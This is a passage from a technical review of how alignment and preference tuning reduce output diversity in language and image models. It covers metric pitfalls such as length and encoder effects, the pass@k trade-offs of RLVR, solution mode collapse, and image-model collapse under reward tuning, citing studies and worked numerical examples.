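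Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF greatly reduced the diversity of outputs for the same prompt, as measured by both wording and sentence embeddings. Diversity across prompts fell much less, and they interpreted this smaller drop as evidence that the model had drifted towards one style for every post. The inference score did not differ meaningfully in either case.

They also tested a model that wrote 16 summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. Its across-prompt diversity, measured on wording and embeddings, was at least as high as the base model's, so using a reward model can't by itself explain the loss under RLHF. A larger KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but it also lowered per-prompt diversity, which is surprising if one expects a model that stays closer to its base to keep more of the base's diversity.

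In a similar test on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspected that the measures were the reason, since these suit outputs of about a sentence, and noted that RLHF often makes answers longer.

### How length distorts the scores

Long texts repeat common words, so they have lower distinct n-gram scores. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) corrects for this with the expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD). For single words, it divides the number of different words $N$ by the number that would be expected if all $C$ words in the text were random picks from a vocabulary of $V$ words:

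$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, 100 random words should include about 95 different ones, and 1,000 random words about 632. The ordinary score falls from 0.95 to 0.63, while EAD is 1 in both cases. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls EAD independent of length, which is exactly true only if all words are equally common. They never are, but on several collections of real conversations EAD stayed roughly steady as length increased, while the ordinary score fell almost in a straight line.

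Other wording measures also depend on text length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) uses a compression program to detect repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. News articles averaging 452 words shrank by a factor of 2.6, and GPT-4's 55-word summaries of them by 2.4, so the journalists' articles looked more repetitive than the summaries. When the researchers cut all the summaries to the same length, those written by models scored as less diverse than those written by people. They recommend reporting four scores alongside text length: compression of the words, compression of the grammatical patterns, repetition of long phrases, and Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between outputs and depends little on length.

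Text length can also affect diversity scores based on sentence embeddings. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to their first 10 words, then their first 20, and so on up to 150. With the DeBERTa encoder, the average distance between comments fell by two thirds, from 0.096 at 10 words to 0.032 at 150, even though the comments and their authors were the same throughout. With BGE, an encoder designed to compare sentences, the distance fell from 0.548 to 0.388. A third encoder, mpnet, showed no steady trend.

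One likely cause is averaging. Suppose an encoder represents a text by the average of its sentence vectors, and any two unrelated sentences have a similarity of 0.1. Two texts of ten unrelated sentences each then have a similarity of about 0.53, because averaging mostly cancels out the differences between sentences and keeps what they share. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) supports this explanation by showing that joining different sentences pushed the vectors together much more than repeating one sentence many times did. An aligned model that covers more points in each answer can therefore appear less diverse.

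*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) shows how much length can matter when models write stories. The paper calculates uncertainty from the models' own probabilities. Instruction tuning reduced Gemma-3-12B's effective number of choices per token from 8.7 to 2.2, but the entropy of the whole story rose by 29%, because the tuned model wrote longer stories and their length was less predictable. Similarly, a text with two choices at each of 30 steps has about a thousand times as many possible versions as one with four choices at each of 10. Even with length held constant and uncertainty per token at its average, the tuned models' answers were more alike in meaning across three model families and four tasks.

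The simplest correction is to compare only outputs of similar length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) ranks each response's diversity among responses of the same length, which also works for measures that favour long texts. Liu and Shu also propose a placebo test. Liu had earlier found that conservatives' comments grew more alike relative to liberals' after late 2022. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length and recalculated the difference. The placebo reproduced 81% of it, even though it kept only the length of the original comments. To apply this test to alignment, an evaluator could replace each model's outputs with random ones of the same length from a pool of both models' answers. If most of the difference in diversity remains, length is probably the cause.

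### Encoders and sample size

The similarity score for two unrelated texts depends on the encoder. The table uses Liu and Shu's average similarities for random pairs of Reddit comments. The last column gives the Vendi Score that sixteen comments would have if every pair had exactly the average similarity.

| Encoder | Average similarity | Average distance | Vendi Score of sixteen comments |
|---|---|---|---|
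| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.076 | 1.6 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.480 | 6.7 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.889 | 15.0 |

A score of 1.6 could therefore mean that a model has collapsed or that the evaluator used DeBERTa, which was never trained to compare sentences. Trying to correct for this by subtracting the average vector from each text's vector can make the problem worse. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment in which writers who saw an idea from an AI produced more similar stories. After subtracting the average vector and rescaling the results to length 1, they found that those stories appeared less similar than the others with all three encoders.

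Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them and how different the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. The Vendi Score consistently beat average distance, and a graph-based measure did best overall. But average distance detected uneven topics poorly with one encoder and well with another. Su and colleagues advise against using average distance, which may be too strict for alignment studies, where an evaluator often has only 16 answers to a prompt instead of 10,000 sentences.

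Average distance has an advantage with so few answers, because its expected value is the same for any number of samples. The Vendi Score can't exceed the number of samples and usually grows with it. If alignment cuts a model's equally likely kinds of answer from ten to five, 16 samples include on average about 8.1 kinds before and 4.9 after, so the measured loss is smaller than the true one. Large samples don't always solve the problem. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, found that the score of ImageNet photographs had almost settled at 5,000 images with cosine similarity but was still rising at 20,000 with a Gaussian kernel. The order-2 version settled with fewer than 10,000 images in both cases. As with FID, a fair comparison needs the same number of samples from the base and aligned models.

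### Errors that count as diversity

Random noise is extremely diverse by all these measures, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing the Vendi Score with a measure of quality. In language models, the noise is often wrong answers. Suppose that a base model attempts a mathematics problem 16 times, gets the right answer 8 times and gives 8 different wrong answers. If only identical answers count as similar, its Vendi Score is 5.7. An aligned model that is right every time scores 1, which is more than four fifths lower, even though it has lost only wrong answers.

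## How much of the lost diversity was worth keeping?

When a diversity score falls after alignment, evaluators can check whether the model has lost anything besides mistakes by measuring diversity only among outputs that pass a quality bar, or by testing whether the model solves more problems when given more attempts.

### Counting only usable outputs

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines "effective semantic diversity" as the variety among good outputs. It compares base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions further trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 tasks, which specified the input but not what to do with it. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two valid programs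 counted as the same if they returned the same results, even if their code differed.

The preference-tuned models were much less diverse than their base models when measured by embedding distance, but their effective semantic diversity was higher by an average of 1.29 standard deviations. It was also higher than that of the models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The results were similar for 100 creative-writing prompts, where a language model judged both the quality of the stories and their similarity.

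In its simplest form, the measure is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts. Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs in 32 attempts, all different, and the aligned model writes 28 valid programs, of which 14 are different. The score rises from 0.25 to 0.44, although half of the aligned model's valid programs are duplicates. Shypula and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Among valid programs, there were more duplicates after preference tuning than after supervised fine-tuning, but the increase in valid programs more than made up for them.

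Their main results for programs average over pairs, counting a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same valid program 16 times and the same broken one 16 times would score 0.52, even though it produced only one distinct working program. For stories, the score multiplies the quality of both stories by their dissimilarity. If the quality of each story rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while dissimilarity halves from 0.6 to 0.3, the score still rises from 0.15 to 0.24. These scores are useful to someone who wants many usable outputs from a fixed number of attempts, but they can't show whether the good outputs are as varied as they were before alignment.

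### Separating lost errors from lost solutions

Karouzos and colleagues compared good outputs only with other good outputs. They studied 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing. Olmo's developers publish the model after each stage of training, so the study could identify the stages at which diversity was lost.

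All 13 versions were trained from the same pretrained model. The Think line was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, was fine-tuned further on data from more varied sources, and then went through its own DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives the change in average embedding distance as a percentage of the pretrained model's value.

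| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both Think and Instruct, most of the loss came from imitating example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. An evaluator who used the fine-tuned model as the baseline would miss this loss. Diversity changed little in the last stage, but these models had little left to lose by then, so the small changes do not show that reinforcement learning is harmless. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost diversity equal to 37% of the pretrained model's in that stage alone. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off the reasoning that Think writes before its answers, the model regained almost no diversity and became less accurate.

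On the story-writing task, quality rose as diversity of meaning fell. The effective number of different stories among 16 dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language model judge preferred the final models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. The final models are therefore better for a user who wants one story, but may not be for someone who wants 16 to choose from.

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues split the loss into removed errors and real narrowing. They calculated the embedding distance among all answers and among correct answers only. Suppose the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.15 among all answers and from 0.25 to 0.10 among correct ones. Real narrowing accounts for 0.15 of the total fall of 0.25, or 60%.

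| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Less than 10% |

Most of the diversity lost on the programming tasks therefore consisted of errors, while most of the diversity lost on IFEval was among correct answers. The programming figures depend on the encoder, though. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of the programs instead, Think's correct solutions looked considerably more uniform than the pretrained model's.

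Even varied errors can be useful. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. If 40% of the answers are right, voting gives the right answer when the wrong ones all differ, but not when they are all the same. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers improved the pretrained model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%, but Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Two models that both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems provide a fairer comparison. The one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%.

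The two studies seem to disagree about whether alignment reduces useful diversity mostly because they count it differently. Shypula and colleagues include the number of valid outputs in their score, so a model that produces more of them can score higher even if it repeats itself more. Both studies found less diversity after alignment when they looked only at outputs that met their quality standard. The base models also differed. Llama 3.1 rarely wrote a valid program before tuning, so tuning could add many, whereas the pretrained Olmo 3 already solved 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt.

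### How pass@k works

The other test of useful diversity is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice $p$ is unknown, so evaluators generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

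If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three answers include no correct one, so pass@3 is $1-56/120$, or 0.53. The simpler formula, applied to the observed success rate of 20%, gives 0.49 and underestimates pass@3 on average. The benchmark score is the average pass@3 over all problems.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

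| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Trained | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pass@1 nearly triples even though the trained model has lost the ability to solve problem B. With seven or more attempts, the base model scores higher than the trained one.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. It compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training, on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of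 quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not teach it new ones. They found that the problems a trained model could solve on AIME24, a mathematics competition, were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's reasoning, though they checked this on only two problems.

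Some of their other experiments help rule out simple explanations. They recovered only a little of the loss by raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Adding a weak KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole curve above the base model's, so not all further training narrows what a model can solve.

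The trade-off also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), models early in supervised fine-tuning had higher pass@k, and later ones had higher pass@1. Blending the weights of an early and a late version kept much of both advantages.

### Does a fall in pass@k mean that nothing new was learned?

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model narrower and so lower the score on other problems.

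In their own run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more went from solved to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct answer among the eight, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. This result is better evidence that RLVR can extend what a model solves than the newly solved problems in the first run, because some problems move in and out of the solved set by chance. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. Sampling the base model twice would show how much movement chance alone produces.

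Losses can also be large while the average looks stable. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that RLVR-trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training. The losses were smaller when training included rehearsal on problems the base model already solved reliably. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model did not. It argues that training helps when the most common answer is correct, and does harm when the correct answer is present but less common.

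Another reply is that making existing skills more reliable may not differ from learning something new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of completing each step. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, it will solve the problem 12% of the time. The model has learned no new steps, but for practical purposes it can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

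*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats the fall in pass@k as an unavoidable result of raising pass@1. The proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem, so training only changes how often the model uses each strategy. If each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, using one more often must reduce success on problems that need another. If only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, the base model will overtake the trained one at large $k$. But if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can use it more often without reducing success on any problem.

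Liu concludes from a theorem that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the theorem assumes fixed success rates, which excludes the improvement in individual steps that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position that fits the experiments better, suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a base model already does well but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

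### Lucky guesses and other limits of a large k

At large $k$, correct answers may be guesses. A model that picks one of four options at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. In principle, a model that chose words at random would eventually write a correct proof, so pass@k means little without a realistic limit on $k$.

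Two teams read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) looked at problems for which only one of 256 answers was correct. About 16% of those correct answers came from a clearly wrong method, and another 16% contained minor mistakes. Yue and colleagues checked the hardest GSM8K problems that their models had solved. The base model reached at least one correct answer through sound reasoning on 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of its 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's lead there, although the samples were small. Guessing is an even less likely explanation in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests.

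*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed an automatic version of this check, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula as Pass@K but counts an answer as correct only if a language model also approves the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three language models as judges on 720 correct solutions. The judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% after a program changed one number in the middle of each. A judge might reasonably excuse one wrong number as a slip, but acceptance rates also changed little when the last quarter of the reasoning was deleted. A high CoT-Pass@K is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning.

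A large $k$ also hides big changes in reliability. At $k=256$, a problem scores 0.99 if the model solves it 2% of the time and practically 1 if the model solves it half the time. Differences in pass@256 come almost entirely from problems with success rates below 1 or 2%. These differences matter to users who can generate hundreds of attempts and check them with, for example, a set of tests or a proof checker. Pass@1 matters more to someone who reads only one answer.

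The limit on answer length can affect a model's score as much as the training does. When Taşaltı and colleagues let models write longer answers, pass@64 changed by more than 50 percentage points, because answers that hit the earlier limit had been counted as wrong. If an aligned model writes out longer reasoning than its base model, a tight limit can make it seem to have lost skill.

### Collapse among correct solutions

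Pass@k stays high if a model always solves a problem in the same way. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench to detect this. Its problems have several correct solutions, such as different ways to colour a graph or to reach a target number. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses, so the measurement needs neither an encoder nor a judge. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, the diversity score is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions:

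$$\mathrm{PCMD}=1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

Counting the different correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts would not be enough. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and divides its correct answers equally among four solutions. After training, it is always right but uses one solution 95% of the time and another 5%.

| | Pass@8 | Average number of correct solutions in 8 attempts | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
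| Before | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| After | 1 | 1.34 | 0.095 |

The number of solutions rises because the model is right more often, which is also why effective semantic diversity rose. Only PCMD shows that two of the four solutions have disappeared and a third has become rare.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on five kinds of problem. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the programming tasks, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one of the methods only 22. Seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were also highly repetitive. They used the equivalent of fewer than 1.5 equally common solutions per problem, even where hundreds existed. GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four solutions to a programming problem in 512 attempts. Without the base versions of these models, however, it isn't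 possible to say how much of the repetition came from alignment.

Training could preserve more of the diversity without reducing accuracy. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution that a model found during training and rehearsed all of them equally often. Averaged over the five kinds of problem, both accuracy and PCMD were higher than with the same training without rehearsal. The extra solutions were also useful when a task changed. After a model had given eight answers, the researchers removed an option from the task, such as an ingredient in a meal-planning problem. Models trained with rehearsal were more likely to have an answer that was still valid. However, PCMD gives all correct solutions equal value, although a rare one may be slower or more expensive to carry out.

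Losing alternative solutions might eventually reduce accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five RLVR recipes and saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training. They attribute the drop to the models' growing reliance on a single strategy, and a warning signal based on that reliance rose before accuracy fell. That timing doesn't prove their explanation, but a training method that kept several strategies in use avoided the drop. In experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues, accuracy held steady or improved as solutions became less varied over eight passes through the training problems, though longer training might have reduced it.

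## What do image models lose when they are tuned on preferences or for safety?

Preference tuning can make an image model's pictures look alike, and tuning that removes unsafe or unwanted content can damage its pictures of related things. The scores developers usually report often miss both losses, because they are computed from one picture at a time or averaged over prompts largely unrelated to the damage.

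### One face, one style, one kind of light

Many developers tune image models on HPS-v2.1, a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between pictures. Its reward is the cosine similarity between a picture's vector and its prompt's vector, but it also gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures, whatever the prompt. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a picture that should have been minimalist but came out oily and over-rendered. HPS-v2.1 gave it a high score, though a person gave it a low one. If the KL penalty is weak, even a small bonus for gloss makes glossy pictures dominate.

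Image models tuned on preferences can lose variety, which Chen and colleagues call preference mode collapse. Some tuned models produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, replaced the requested painting style with one polished look, and overexposed scenes that should have been dark. To measure this, the researchers built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts with 800 for each of four kinds of variety.

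| Kind | What the prompts specify | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The age, ethnicity, gender and features of a person in a portrait | Average cosine similarity between all pairs of faces, in the feature space of a face-recognition network |
| Style | One of 27 painting styles | Image Retrieval Score against real paintings, divided by the score of held-out real paintings |
| Layout | Two to five objects of one type, from 80 types | One minus the average overlap of the objects' positions in different pictures for the same prompt |
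| Tone | A level of saturation, contrast or brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of these three properties across the pictures |

The style score uses the retrieval method of Dombrowski and colleagues, with an encoder that responds to artistic style. For the layout score, a detector draws a box around each object in two pictures. The software pairs boxes across the pictures to maximize their total overlap, then divides that total by the number of objects in the picture that has more.

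The base model was FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model. Chen and colleagues tuned it on HPS-v2.1 with three existing methods (DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO) and their own, D²-Align. Higher scores are better in every column except identity, where a lower score means more varied faces.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 reward | Identity | Style | Layout | Tone | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
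| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.636 |

The model with the highest reward, Flow-GRPO, scored worst on every kind of variety. It lost three quarters of the base model's style score and more than half of its tone score. On GenEval, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO also made the model considerably worse at drawing what the prompt describes.

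Twenty people checked the results on 80 sets of pictures by choosing the model that best showed the requested variety. If people liked all five models equally, each would get 20% of the votes. For tone, the base model got 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%, so people also saw the loss that the software had measured.

### Following varied instructions is not the same as varying

DivGenBench mostly tests whether different prompts still produce different images. A model that always generated the same image for a given prompt could get excellent scores for identity, style and tone, because these scores pool images from different prompts. Only the layout score compares several images from the same prompt, and it measures just the objects' positions.

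The four scores also don't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. If half the pictures have an average brightness of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.3, even if the model drew the bright scenes dark and the dark scenes bright. Mistakes can also raise the layout score. Two pictures with three boats in the same places have an overlap of 1, so their score is 0. If one has an extra boat, the overlap falls to 3/4 and the score rises to 0.25. This problem doesn't account for the collapse, though. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO sometimes drew the wrong number of objects, which would have made their layouts seem more varied, but they still scored below the base model.

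Adding rewards to prevent collapse can make a model's pictures vary more between prompts without making them vary more for the same prompt. When Chen and colleagues added the CLIP score (the similarity between a picture and its prompt in CLIP's feature space) to the reward, Flow-GRPO's style score rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone score from 0.168 to 0.316. A reward for matching the prompt encourages different pictures for different prompts, but it doesn't encourage variety among pictures for the same prompt. Passaro and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on several preference rewards as well as GenEval. Its diversity on a single prompt was 0.102, compared with 0.109 for a model trained with the same method on GenEval alone.

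### Correcting the reward

D²-Align tries to remove the reward model's bias instead of limiting how far the image model can move. Chen and colleagues had noticed that HPS-v2.1 gives a glossy picture a lower score if they add the word "realistic" to the prompt that it sees. D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$. If $e$ is the prompt's vector, the method calculates the reward with a shifted vector $\tilde e$:

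$$e_{\pm}=\frac{e\pm b}{\|e\pm b\|},\qquad \tilde e=e_-+1.5\,(e_+-e_-)$$

The training has two stages. The first keeps the image model fixed and adjusts $b$ to give the model's existing pictures the highest possible reward. The second keeps $b$ fixed and trains the image model on the shifted reward. This may work because the base model's ordinary pictures already score well under the shifted reward, so adding gloss raises the reward less.

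The results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the corrected direction and how much from milder tuning. D²-Align tuned the image model for 20 steps and reached a reward of 0.343, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps and reached 0.361 and 0.367. When Chen and colleagues added their vector to DanceGRPO without changing its other settings, the style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205, but the reward fell to 0.319, barely above the base model's 0.310. Part of that drop is intended if some of the original reward was for gloss. Milder tuning also can't easily explain why D²-Align's pictures were more varied than the base model's. Still, a comparison at equal reward would be more convincing.

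### Comparing models at the same reward

As tuning continues, reward tends to rise and diversity tends to fall, so a slow method can seem to preserve diversity just because it has made less progress. Passaro and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models at the first checkpoint (saved version) that reaches a target reward. They ran their own method and its main baseline three times at each setting, and counted a setting as successful only if all three runs reached the target reward.

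They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, GenEval and drawing legible text. For each of 256 prompts, they generated 64 pictures with the tuned model and 64 with the base model. They measured diversity by the average DreamSim distance between pictures for the same prompt, and drift by the Fréchet distance between the two sets. Because each set has only 64 pictures, the Fréchet distances are very large and are useful only for comparison with one another.

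The text task shows why drift should be compared at matched reward. The baseline method, RAM, uses a KL penalty with an adjustable strength $\beta$. Its average Fréchet distance from the base model was 137 at $\beta=5$ and 122 at $\beta=6$, but not every run at $\beta=6$ reached the target reward, so the lower drift could just reflect the lower reward. A stronger penalty can also make training unstable. On GenEval, every run at $\beta=4$ peaked and then got worse.

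Passaro and colleagues suggest that the penalty has limited effect because it acts on the steps by which the model turns noise into a picture, and not directly on the finished pictures. They keep this penalty but add a second reward that depends on the whole set of outputs:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x)=r(x)+\lambda\,d(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the original reward for picture $x$, $d(x)$ is the distributional reward, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $d(x)$. In the MMD version, $d(x)$ is the picture's average distance from the current model's pictures minus its average distance from the base model's pictures, all for the same prompt.

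Suppose a base model draws glossy and matte pictures equally often, and the tuned model draws 90% glossy ones. Let the distance between a glossy and a matte picture be 1, and the distance between two pictures of the same kind be 0. A glossy picture gets $d=0.1-0.5=-0.4$, and a matte one gets $d=0.9-0.5=+0.4$. The bonus pushes the tuned model back towards matte pictures, which it now draws only 10% of the time. If the model returned to an even split, both values would be zero.

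The Fréchet version rewards pictures that bring the mean and covariance of the features back towards the base model's. The DreamSim version rewards a picture only for differing from others for the same prompt, so it encourages variety without pulling the model back towards the base. The table shows the results on GenEval at a reward of 0.96.

| Model | Diversity | Drift (Fréchet distance) |
|---|---|---|
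| Base model | 0.302 | – |
| KL penalty only | 0.174 | 119.9 |
| With MMD reward | 0.196 | 110.8 |
| With Fréchet reward | 0.193 | 112.0 |
| With DreamSim reward | 0.225 | 114.5 |

Passaro and colleagues report up to 29% more diversity and up to 12% less drift than with the KL penalty alone, but no single model achieved both. The DreamSim reward produced the 29% gain in diversity, from 0.174 to 0.225. The 12% reduction in drift comes from the text task, where the Fréchet reward lowered the distance in DINOv2 features from 662 to 585. The most diverse model in the table had still lost a quarter of the base model's diversity.

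Diversity also fell on prompts outside the training task. With the KL penalty alone, tuning on GenEval reduced diversity by 42% on GenEval prompts and by 22% on DrawBench, a separate collection of varied prompts. Evaluators should therefore test both kinds of prompt. The distributional rewards reduced the loss of diversity on both and added only 3–9% to the time per training step. But because the MMD and Fréchet versions pull the model towards the base model, they also preserve its biases.

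### When a measure is also a training target

A measure stops being independent evidence once a model has trained on it, because training can exploit the measure's flaws. For example, a model rewarded for DreamSim distance could learn to make changes that the encoder exaggerates but people hardly notice, so the score would rise more than the variety it is meant to measure.

The diversity scores come from two branches of DreamSim, one based on the DINO encoder and the other on OpenCLIP. The DreamSim reward used only the DINO branch, so the OpenCLIP branch is left for testing. On the text task, the tuned model scores as more diverse than its base on one branch and less diverse on the other.

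| Model | DINO branch, used in training | OpenCLIP branch, held out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.307 | 0.258 |
| KL penalty only | 0.292 | 0.192 |
| With DreamSim reward | 0.355 | 0.224 |

The model with the DreamSim reward is 16% more diverse than the base model when measured with the DINO branch, but 13% less diverse when measured with the OpenCLIP branch. Most of this disagreement probably doesn't come from training on the DINO branch, because the model with only the KL penalty was trained on neither branch and still shows a 5% loss with DINO and a 26% loss with OpenCLIP. Compared with that model, the DreamSim reward raised diversity by 22% on DINO and by 17% on OpenCLIP, which was held out. The improvement therefore carried over to the held-out branch, although the branch used for training exaggerated it somewhat.

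Passaro and colleagues leave such results out when they count which method won. For the DreamSim version, they exclude the DINO branch and the Fréchet distance in DINOv2 features, because DINOv2 is a later encoder in the same family as DINO. They keep all the measures for the Fréchet version because it trained on features from three other encoders, and for the MMD version because it used the image model's own compressed representation of pictures instead of a separate encoder.

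Changing the encoder makes the evaluation only partly independent of the training objective. The Fréchet version was trained to reduce one Fréchet distance and then evaluated using the same formula with different features, so both distances could miss a collapse onto a few narrow peaks. A measure with a different formula, such as coverage or the Vendi Score, would be a stronger check if it also used an encoder not used in training.

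A measure can also miss a loss even if it isn't used in training. In the first 30 steps of one GenEval experiment with a weak KL penalty, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.84 to 1.12, although the model wasn't being trained on it, while DreamSim diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.179. ImageReward scores each picture separately, so it can't detect that the pictures for a prompt have become nearly identical.

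### Removing a concept from a model

Developers also tune image models to stop them from producing certain content, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a particular person. To show that the model's other images have not got worse, they commonly generate images from COCO captions and report FID and the CLIP score. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) does this with 10,000 captions. When it removes one of ten kinds of object, it also checks whether the model can still draw the other nine.

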